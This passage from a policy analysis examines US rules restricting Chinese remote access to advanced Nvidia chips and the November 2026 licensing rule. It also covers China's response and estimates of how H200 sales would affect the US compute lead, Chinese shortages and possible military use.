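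Shell companies can also hide who is renting the servers. A Singapore firm with a Chinese parent can sign a lease in its own name, and a broker can rent a block of servers and sublet it. Data-centre owners have little reason to look closely at a customer that fills the building. Nvidia tried to limit this trade before the government stepped in. In July 2026 it cut off about half of its Asian buyers and told data-centre operators to get more than half of their business from companies outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*.

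Even an honest owner sees less of its customers' work than the argument for renting requires. It knows how many chips a customer uses and when. But a large tenant usually runs its own software on machines set aside for it, so the owner can't easily tell whether the tenant is training a chatbot or simulating a missile. A heavy, steady load across thousands of connected chips suggests training, but it doesn't show what the training is for.

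The most serious objection is that the customer keeps the trained model. The laboratory downloads the parameters and can run them on any hardware it has. DeepSeek could pre-train V4 on Blackwells and then serve it on Huawei's Ascend chips, so closing its account afterwards would have slowed work on its next model but not affected V4. Rental gives the supplier power over future training and over queries run on the rented chips. The AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports of some models' parameters, but the November rule removed that restriction.

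The US government cannot directly cut off Chinese customers who rent computing power in a third country. In Malaysia, for example, that decision belongs to the data center's owner, which has borrowed money on the basis of its Chinese contracts. To make the owner cut off those customers, the US government has to threaten to blacklist it or withhold future chips, and the owner and its lenders bear much of the cost. Renting out chips inside the United States would avoid that problem and bring more of the income to American companies, though a Chinese laboratory may hesitate to keep its most valuable work within reach of American courts.

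### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power. Computing power given to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo also counts towards the limit.

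The limit applies to the combined TPP of all the chips those customers use. It would be exceeded by 758 H200s, each rated at 15,832 TPP, or by 223 B300s, the Nvidia Blackwell chips that match the traces in DeepSeek's V4-Flash. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy chips with more than twice the limit's total TPP each year without a licence.

A Chinese laboratory can still do useful work below the limit. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H200s. The same training would take about five months on 758 chips, compared with about two on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. But V3 is two years old, and leading American runs now use about 100,000 chips. A laboratory could also rent 700 H200s in each of several unconnected data centres. These would suit experiments and answering queries, but not a large training run, because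 its chips must constantly exchange results. BIS also counts data centres as one if they are digitally linked and share work, so an operator can't avoid the limit simply by dividing a cluster between two sites.

Several provisions deal with hidden ownership. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the limit covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad and customers elsewhere that train models for Chinese companies. Suppliers must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The rule also applies after the chips are sold. An operator that installed Nvidia servers for local customers needs permission before giving Chinese companies access above the limit, according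 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regards as likely places for diversion to China. American companies with data centres there don't need this licence, provided their suppliers file monthly reports. BIS also says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it will consider penalties, including import restrictions, for countries that tolerate evasion. Another provision gives Chinese chip designers fewer ways to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

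Operators that already exceed the limit have from 19 November until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS will review their applications case by case, whereas applicants for most direct sales to Chinese companies can expect a refusal. Under the rules, a Chinese company therefore now has a better chance of renting a Blackwell than of buying one.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, could matter a great deal to a company like ByteDance. It covers only computing power used exclusively for that purpose, and systems that generate text, images or video don't qualify. It is unclear how long the exemption lasts, but Katten notes that the introduction to the rule appears to give operators serving such systems only 90 days before they need a licence. The other large gap is that Chinese companies can still rent chips in American data centres,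 because those chips have not been exported.

### Was the renting already illegal?

BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already required a licence for some of this business. It considers a chip in Malaysia to be "for" a Chinese company if that company, working remotely, accounts for more than 50 percent of the chip's use. Suppliers and data centres that thought they were complying may therefore have been breaking the law for three years. BIS encourages them to report themselves, while Katten advises them to speak to a lawyer first.

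Lawyers have good reason to doubt this reading. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts it with earlier advice that computing services fell outside the rules. BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control such services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but Congress has not enacted it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

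BIS may have drafted the new control with that weakness in mind. The control formally regulates the movement and use of chips, which the agency clearly has power over, and operators that keep serving Chinese customers without a licence could face "future export restrictions". A court might still decide that BIS is in effect regulating a service. If the agency is right about 2023, whoever supplied rented Blackwell chips to a Chinese laboratory probably needed a licence when that laboratory was the main user. Otherwise, the laboratories used a lawful route that the US government was slow to close.

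### What the rule does to the argument from dependence

If the estimates hold, the rule closes off overseas rental, which accounted for most Chinese spending on advanced American chips. It also ends the arrangement that left Chinese developers most vulnerable to an American cut-off. IFP forecasts that losing all overseas rental would leave China with about a third less advanced compute at the end of 2027 than it would otherwise have had. The best laboratories would probably lose more than the average, since they are the ones that chose Blackwell for pre-training. Withholding new H200s would take years to do comparable harm.

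Washington announced this cut-off without asking for anything in return, so November 2026 did not test whether rental gives it leverage. Licensing could still provide that test, because BIS will review applications case by case. If BIS grants a fair number of licences and can withdraw them, Chinese companies will have something to lose, and Washington will know which companies they are. If BIS refuses nearly all of them, Chinese companies will adjust, and threatening to end offshore rental will give Washington no leverage because they will have no offshore rental left.

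Nobody seems to have planned the rule as part of a strategy to make Chinese firms dependent on US technology. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, although BIS is part of Lutnick's Commerce Department. Rush Doshi, who directed China policy at the National Security Council under Biden, thinks the scandal over Huang's affair drove the decision, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the scandal had called into question the argument for selling chips, as AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports. The scandal may have discredited the people who made that argument, but it doesn't affect whether Chinese developers depend on Nvidia.

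### China's reply

Beijing objected much more strongly to losing rented chips than it had to going without the H200. The day after BIS released the rule, a foreign ministry spokesman called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In Hong Kong, shares in MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 percent that day, while SMIC's rose by as much as 9 percent. Beijing itself had turned down most of the H200s, so its objection suggests that it valued the rented Blackwells more, or that it wants to decide when to give up American chips.

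Beijing had an easy way to retaliate. In late 2025 it had suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in semiconductors and weapons. The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, and China could restore the ban just by letting the suspension lapse (Stan, *China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit*, 2026). Instead, on 24 November, days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Beijing extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026).

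China announced export controls on advanced humanoid robots on 30 November. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), links them to American restrictions on foreign robots in July, not to the chip rule. So by early December, China had not carried out its threat. But its pause on further rare earth controls ends on 10 January, and the minerals suspension ends on 27 January. Both dates fall before existing data centres need a licence to keep serving Chinese customers, so Beijing can bargain over those licences before its companies lose much.

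### Who supplies Southeast Asia now

The rule has already hurt the region's data centres. An industry insider told Yicai that Nvidia had asked partners, including the server makers Dell and Supermicro, to suspend shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Lenders have delayed a loan extension for a company in Malaysia that has many Chinese clients. Nanos and colleagues report that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

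Yicai's data-centre expert expects operators to look for customers outside China or try other suppliers, including Chinese chip makers, whose products he thinks still need time to mature. Bessent had hoped to keep Huawei's equipment from spreading this way. It is unlikely to spread quickly, because Huawei can't meet demand even at home, and BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere could break American rules.

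The risk that data centres in Malaysia and Thailand will turn to Chinese chips will grow if Chinese output rises late in the decade while American licences remain slow. Both countries have committed land, power and public support to the data centres, which will need chips. AMD can't replace the delayed supply because the US licensing rule covers its chips too.

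## What the chips add to China's AI and military capacity

If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, Chinese companies would gain computing power equal to about two thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce that year. Supporters of the sales have to show that Nvidia's income, developers' reliance on CUDA and any leverage for Washington outweigh that gain.

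### How the chips compare

A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of calculations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The other ratings below are calculated the same way from Nvidia's specifications, SemiAnalysis's figures for the 910C and the roadmap Huawei published in September 2025.

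| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | Nvidia |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | Nvidia; James |
| Nvidia Blackwell B300 | about 54,000 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | Nvidia |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | SemiAnalysis |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | Huawei |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | Huawei |

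The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP but only 20 percent more bandwidth. Blackwell has 3.4 times the H200's TPP and 1.7 times its bandwidth. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. An old chip therefore falls behind more slowly at inference, which often depends on bandwidth, than at training. Del Sozzo and colleagues also calculate that the looser rules shrink the gap between the chips Washington restricts and the ones it allows from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

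The 910C has about 79 percent of the H200's TPP, 67 percent of its bandwidth and 91 percent of its memory. These shares are all higher than the "half to a third" that Patel cited to Huang. DeepSeek's researchers found that in practice the 910C delivers about 60 percent of the performance of an Nvidia chip, which McGuire identifies as the H100 in one place and the H200 in another.

Patel's range is right for one important kind of work, training in the eight-bit format FP8. The H200 calculates twice as fast in FP8 as in 16-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same for both because TPP multiplies speed by the number of bits. The 910C has no FP8 hardware, so a laboratory that trains in FP8 would have to use 16-bit numbers on it and would get about 39 percent of the H200's speed. The range also fits the newer 950PR, which has half the H200's TPP and a third of its bandwidth.

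McGuire treats the lower TPP of the 950 chips as a sign that SMIC is struggling. That may be true, but the 950s support FP8 and are about a quarter faster than the 910C in that format. Huawei doesn't plan to release a chip that beats the H200 until the Ascend 960, due in the last quarter of 2027.

### What 600,000 H200s amount to

CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* describes about 600,000 chips. At about 16,000 TPP each, they total 9.6 billion TPP, or 800 times the threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access. The threshold doesn't mark the point at which compute becomes dangerous, so the multiple is a poor measure of risk. Comparing BIS's approvals with the threshold does show how much it was willing to license earlier in the year. If the 150,000 chips it approved for Tencent were all H200s, they would total nearly 200 times the computing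 power Chinese customers can now rent at one foreign data centre without a licence.

China's own output is a better comparison. McGuire's median estimate is that Huawei will make one million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, or about 10 billion TPP. His high estimate is twice that. Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 14 billion TPP, falls between the two. James puts Huawei's capacity this year at about 750,000 chips. If so, the H200s in Hong Kong would at least match a year's output.

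The same chips are a small part of what Nvidia makes. McGuire estimates that three million H200s would represent about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026, which implies a total of around 530 billion TPP. In computing power, the chips in Hong Kong therefore equal about a week of Nvidia's production and about eight months of Huawei's. Huang's description of the sales as minor and McGuire's description of them as a massive risk are both consistent with these figures.

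The H200s would also bring in memory that China can't import separately. Each one carries six stacks of HBM3E, for a total of 3.6 million stacks, about a third of what Chinese firms acquired before the December 2024 ban.

The total compute in each country is harder to estimate. Huang told Patel that the United States has 100 times as much as anywhere else. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, working with Epoch AI, found a much smaller gap in their database of large AI computers. In March 2025, American machines provided about three quarters of the database's total performance and Chinese machines about 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. The database covers only a fraction of the world's AI computers and may miss Chinese ones that owners prefer to hide. But the gap in existing machines should be smaller than the gap in annual production, because many Chinese data centres contain American chips.

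### How far the sales would cut the US lead

The table below combines these estimates. It divides the computing power Nvidia would have left for customers outside China in 2026 by what China would gain from Huawei and H200s. The calculation assumes that Nvidia can't increase its total output, so every chip it sends to China is one fewer for customers elsewhere.

| H200s sold to China in 2026 | Lead if Huawei makes McGuire's median | Lead on Epoch AI's estimate | Lead if Huawei makes McGuire's high figure |
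|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 times | 38 times | 26 times |
| 600,000 | 26 times | 22 times | 17 times |
| 890,000 | 21 times | 18 times | 15 times |
| 3 million | 8 times | 8 times | 7 times |

If the US sells no advanced chips to China, the size of its lead in computing power depends mostly on how many chips Huawei can make, which nobody outside China knows. If it sold three million H200s, Huawei's output would hardly matter, because the American chips would provide far more computing power than the Chinese ones.

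The 890,000 row is based on the January 2026 rule, which caps sales to China at half of US sales. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates the cap from US sales of a little under two million H200s and similar AMD chips. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire estimates a cap of one million H200s and says Nvidia could perhaps sell another million H100s under the same formula. BIS had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May, which is close to the lower estimate, though that could be a coincidence.

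McGuire also wrote in January that one million H200s would increase the compute China installs in 2026 by 250 percent. By his own median estimate of Huawei's output, the increase would be about 150 percent, which would bring the total to about 250 percent of what it would be without the chips. He may have confused the increase with the new total, or used a lower estimate of Chinese production. His claim that three million H200s would at least triple the compute China adds holds even with his high estimate of Huawei's output. CNAS's warning that sales could triple it is also consistent with these estimates.

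In scenarios published in December 2025, before the January rule, IFP estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China if no chips were exported or smuggled. The range depends mainly on the number format, because Blackwell can use four-bit numbers and Huawei's older chips can't. Large H200 exports would cut the lead to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. The 6.7 figure is close to the bottom row of the table. By McGuire's figures for Nvidia, China would have to buy about 15 million H200s, many times the cap, to cut the lead to 1.2 times.

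These leads are all larger than the real one because they leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and the other Nvidia chips that reach China. H200 sales would therefore add proportionally less to what Chinese companies can use. The November rule, however, makes H200s more useful to laboratories that have lost their rented Blackwells.

ITIF reasonably points out that the H200 isn't America's best chip, and the lead in the table holds even in the worst row. But Chinese firms can make up for an older chip by buying more. Matching a training run on 100,000 B300s would take about 340,000 H200s, so the stock in Hong Kong could support one such run with chips to spare. In McGuire's scenario of three million H200s, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would each get 750,000. The largest AI data centre operating when he wrote, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about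 275,000.

Chinese companies might also use the extra compute to compete abroad. *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti 2025) reports that executives at leading American laboratories expected the H200 to bring new competition from companies such as Alibaba. The January rule is meant to prevent this by barring H200s from Chinese-owned data centres in other countries. Chinese firms could keep the H200s at home and send their Ascends abroad instead, as McGuire points out, but they have few Ascends to send while the chip shortage lasts.

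### Whether China already has enough compute

Huang told Patel that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary capacity, and that China has plenty of it. He said Huawei ships "millions" of chips a year, that 7-nanometre chips are "essentially Hopper", and that developers trained most of today's models on Hopper. The comparison is fair for the 910C's TPP but too generous for the 950s. Nearly every outside estimate of Huawei's output is lower than "millions". Still, CSIS thinks China has enough chips to match one leading American training run, so Huang is probably right that a determined Chinese effort could train a model like Mythos.

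Patel accepted that China could train such a model, but replied that there is no threshold beyond which more compute stops helping. He said what matters is who gets there first and how many copies of the model they can run, since a hacker with a million copies is far more dangerous than one with a thousand. The number of copies a company can run rises in step with its number of chips, so even if China has enough chips to train the model, H200s would let it run more copies. Huang answered that Patel's argument works only at extremes, as if any compute for China meant that America would lose everything. Patel hadn't claimed that, and Huang's reply doesn't address the effect of adding a few hundred thousand chips.

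Huang also argued that cheap energy makes up for weaker chips, because China can connect four or ten times as many of them. Electricity does limit American data centres more than Chinese ones. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei's 384-chip machine provides about 1.7 times as much computing power as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell machine and uses nearly four times as much electricity. China can supply that electricity, but it needs about three Huawei chips to replace each Blackwell, and energy doesn't help Huawei make them.

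To support his point, Huang said that China has data centres that are "completely empty, fully powered". If so, they support Patel's argument more than Huang's. Chinese demand is well above supply, so the data centres are probably empty because their owners can't get chips, not because they lack customers. Imported H200s could go straight into those buildings. Cheap power also removes the main drawback of an older chip, which is that it uses more electricity for the same work.

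His last argument was that algorithms matter more than hardware. He said Moore's law now improves hardware by about 25 percent a year, while computer science can still give a tenfold improvement. The 25 percent understates hardware progress, since the doubling time Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's chips implies growth of about 62 percent a year. Better algorithms have clearly helped Chinese laboratories, and DeepSeek is the best example. But an algorithm that makes each chip ten times as productive also makes each additional chip ten times as useful. Researchers also need chips to find such algorithms, because they have to test many ideas that fail.

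In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how Chinese developers have responded to the controls. They counted how often developers copied, or "forked", language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub around major US policy announcements. Forks of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones, and the difference was largest around export controls. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and making inference more efficient.

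This fits Huang's account of innovation under constraint, though Jin and colleagues claim only an association. The October 2022 controls came a month before the release of ChatGPT, which changed what AI researchers everywhere were working on, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Forks also measure interest rather than progress at the frontier. Their findings also suggest that open collaboration has limits. Volunteers who adapt an open model often improve on the original, but the improvement shrinks as models grow, and compute matters most for large models.

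Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, which are now mostly Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Huang's supporters can cite this as evidence that the controls have delayed China very little. But the estimate compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese companies with American ones. It also doesn't measure what Chinese labs can do without American chips, because several of their best models show signs of having been developed on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Labs can train their models partly on the outputs of better ones, which narrows the gap on tests but doesn't give them the compute to lead or to serve as many users.

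### What Chinese companies say and pay

Chinese executives and officials have repeatedly said they lack chips. Premier Li Qiang and DeepSeek's Liang have both said so publicly, according to CFR, and DeepSeek said the same in its December 2025 technical paper on V3.2. According to an unconfirmed leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with investors, DeepSeek wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and got about 16,000. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting customers' existing needs used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote far more to research.

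In May 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. By November the company said it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because it couldn't get enough AI chips. Lau's remark supports Huang, at least for a rich company that had stockpiled chips. The November statement probably reflects the loss of the H20.

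Prices are better evidence of a chip shortage than executives' statements, because executives may blame a shortage for disappointing results. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than $110,000 per chip, four times the official Chinese price of about $27,000, though part of the difference pays for the rest of the server and the seller's risk. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports a lower price of 437,350 yuan (about $66,000) per card, from a university's procurement result dated 21 October. Even that is more than twice the official price, and buyers wouldn't pay it if China had plenty of chips. But Beijing's import limits also help keep prices up, so American controls aren't the only cause.

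The three largest Chinese internet companies are also buying weaker chips in bulk. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards from Nvidia, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. The card complies with US export limits. Since 2023, US rules have required a licence for any AI chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. If the card is below that level, three million of them would total less than 14.4 billion TPP. That could still be more than the total for the H200s in Hong Kong, but some of the cards may not be delivered, and graphics cards usually lack the fast links between chips that a large training run needs.

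### What is known about military use

The best public records of Chinese military purchases show small numbers of American chips. For *Silicon Twist* (2022), Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu of Georgetown University examined purchase records that Chinese military units and their suppliers published over eight months of 2020. They could identify 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. The purchases were legal at the time. In January 2024, Reuters found tenders from after the US ban. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which is under US sanctions for its military ties, had bought six Nvidia A100s, and a military unit in Wuxi had sought three A100s and an H100.

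Huang said on CNN in July 2025 that the Chinese military wouldn't rely on American chips because Washington could cut them off, but these documents indicate that some units did want them. The documents don't show that the military depends on American chips. Nobody can estimate its total demand from these records either, because units probably don't publish tenders for their most sensitive work.

Official findings mostly concern companies' ties to the military. The Pentagon put Tencent on its list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2025, a label Tencent disputes. The listing doesn't mean that investigators found Tencent using its chips for military work. But a year later BIS began approving chips for the company, and its rule requires exporters to certify that the chips won't serve military or intelligence purposes. McGuire thinks Commerce has little ability to prove such a certification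 false. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek supports China's military and appears more than 150 times in military and defence-industry procurement records. Reuters couldn't verify the claim, which concerns the use of DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, rather than its chips.

Everything beyond this is inference. The armed forces could rent H200s from a Chinese cloud company, or use a model that a commercial laboratory trained on them. H200s could also help the military indirectly, because each one that Tencent installs leaves a Huawei chip for another buyer. All three are plausible, but no public record shows how much any of them matters. Export controls can't stop small-scale military work, because a drone that recognises targets needs only a small model, and a university can buy half a dozen chips on the grey market. They can affect military uses that depend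 on the strongest models and on running many copies of them, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software. For those uses, H200 sales help the military about as much as they help Chinese AI in general.

Michael Horowitz, who directs Perry World House and contributed to CFR's discussion, expects a long competition for AI markets. He thinks military competition could peak sooner, since many American commanders believe Xi wants the ability to invade Taiwan by 2027. If they are right, compute that China gets in 2026 matters more than any dependence on US technology that might develop over a decade.

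### How much compute a dollar of sales hands over

Chip prices make it possible to compare what Nvidia earns with what China gets. The table uses about $12,000 for an H20, $27,000 for an H200 and Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 for a B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China.

| For each $1 million of sales | Chips | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 83 | 197,000 | 333 TB/s |
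| H200 | 37 | 586,000 | 178 TB/s |
| Blackwell B300 | 25 | 1,350,000 | 200 TB/s |

A dollar spent on Blackwells would give China more than twice as much processing power as a dollar spent on H200s and nearly seven times as much as one spent on H20s. Selling Blackwells would therefore be the worst choice for Washington if its main concern is AI training. The H20 provides the most bandwidth per dollar, so selling it was a poor choice if the main concern is inference. The RTX Pro 5500 costs about $11,700 and would provide at most about 410,000 TPP per $1 million, less than the H200.

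Financial Express reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in the quarter to October. If all of those sales had been H200s, China would have received about 89,000 chips, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 1.4 billion. Huawei produces that much in about five weeks, by Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia spends about 7 percent of its revenue on research, so the sales would add about $176 million to its research budget, but only if it couldn't have sold the chips to anyone else.

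The sales add less computing power to China's total if some of the American chips replace Chinese ones. If a Huawei chip does 60 percent of the work of an H200, the net gains are as follows.

| Huawei chips that go unsold for each H200 sold | H200s' worth of compute China gains per $1 million of sales | H200s' worth of compute China gains for each order Huawei loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | Huawei loses no orders |
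| 0.2 | 33 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.4 |

The top row is closest to reality in 2026 because Huawei can sell every chip it makes. Washington would be letting China buy 37 H200s' worth of compute for each $1 million while taking almost no sales from Huawei. Even at a displacement of 0.2, China would gain more than four H200s' worth of compute for each order Huawei lost.

The 950 chips, which make up a growing part of Huawei's output, have about half the H200's TPP. Each H200 sold therefore adds to China's compute unless it displaces about two 950s. To offset a million H200s, Huawei would have to lose orders for about two million 950s that it could otherwise have filled, but Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million Ascends of all types in 2026.
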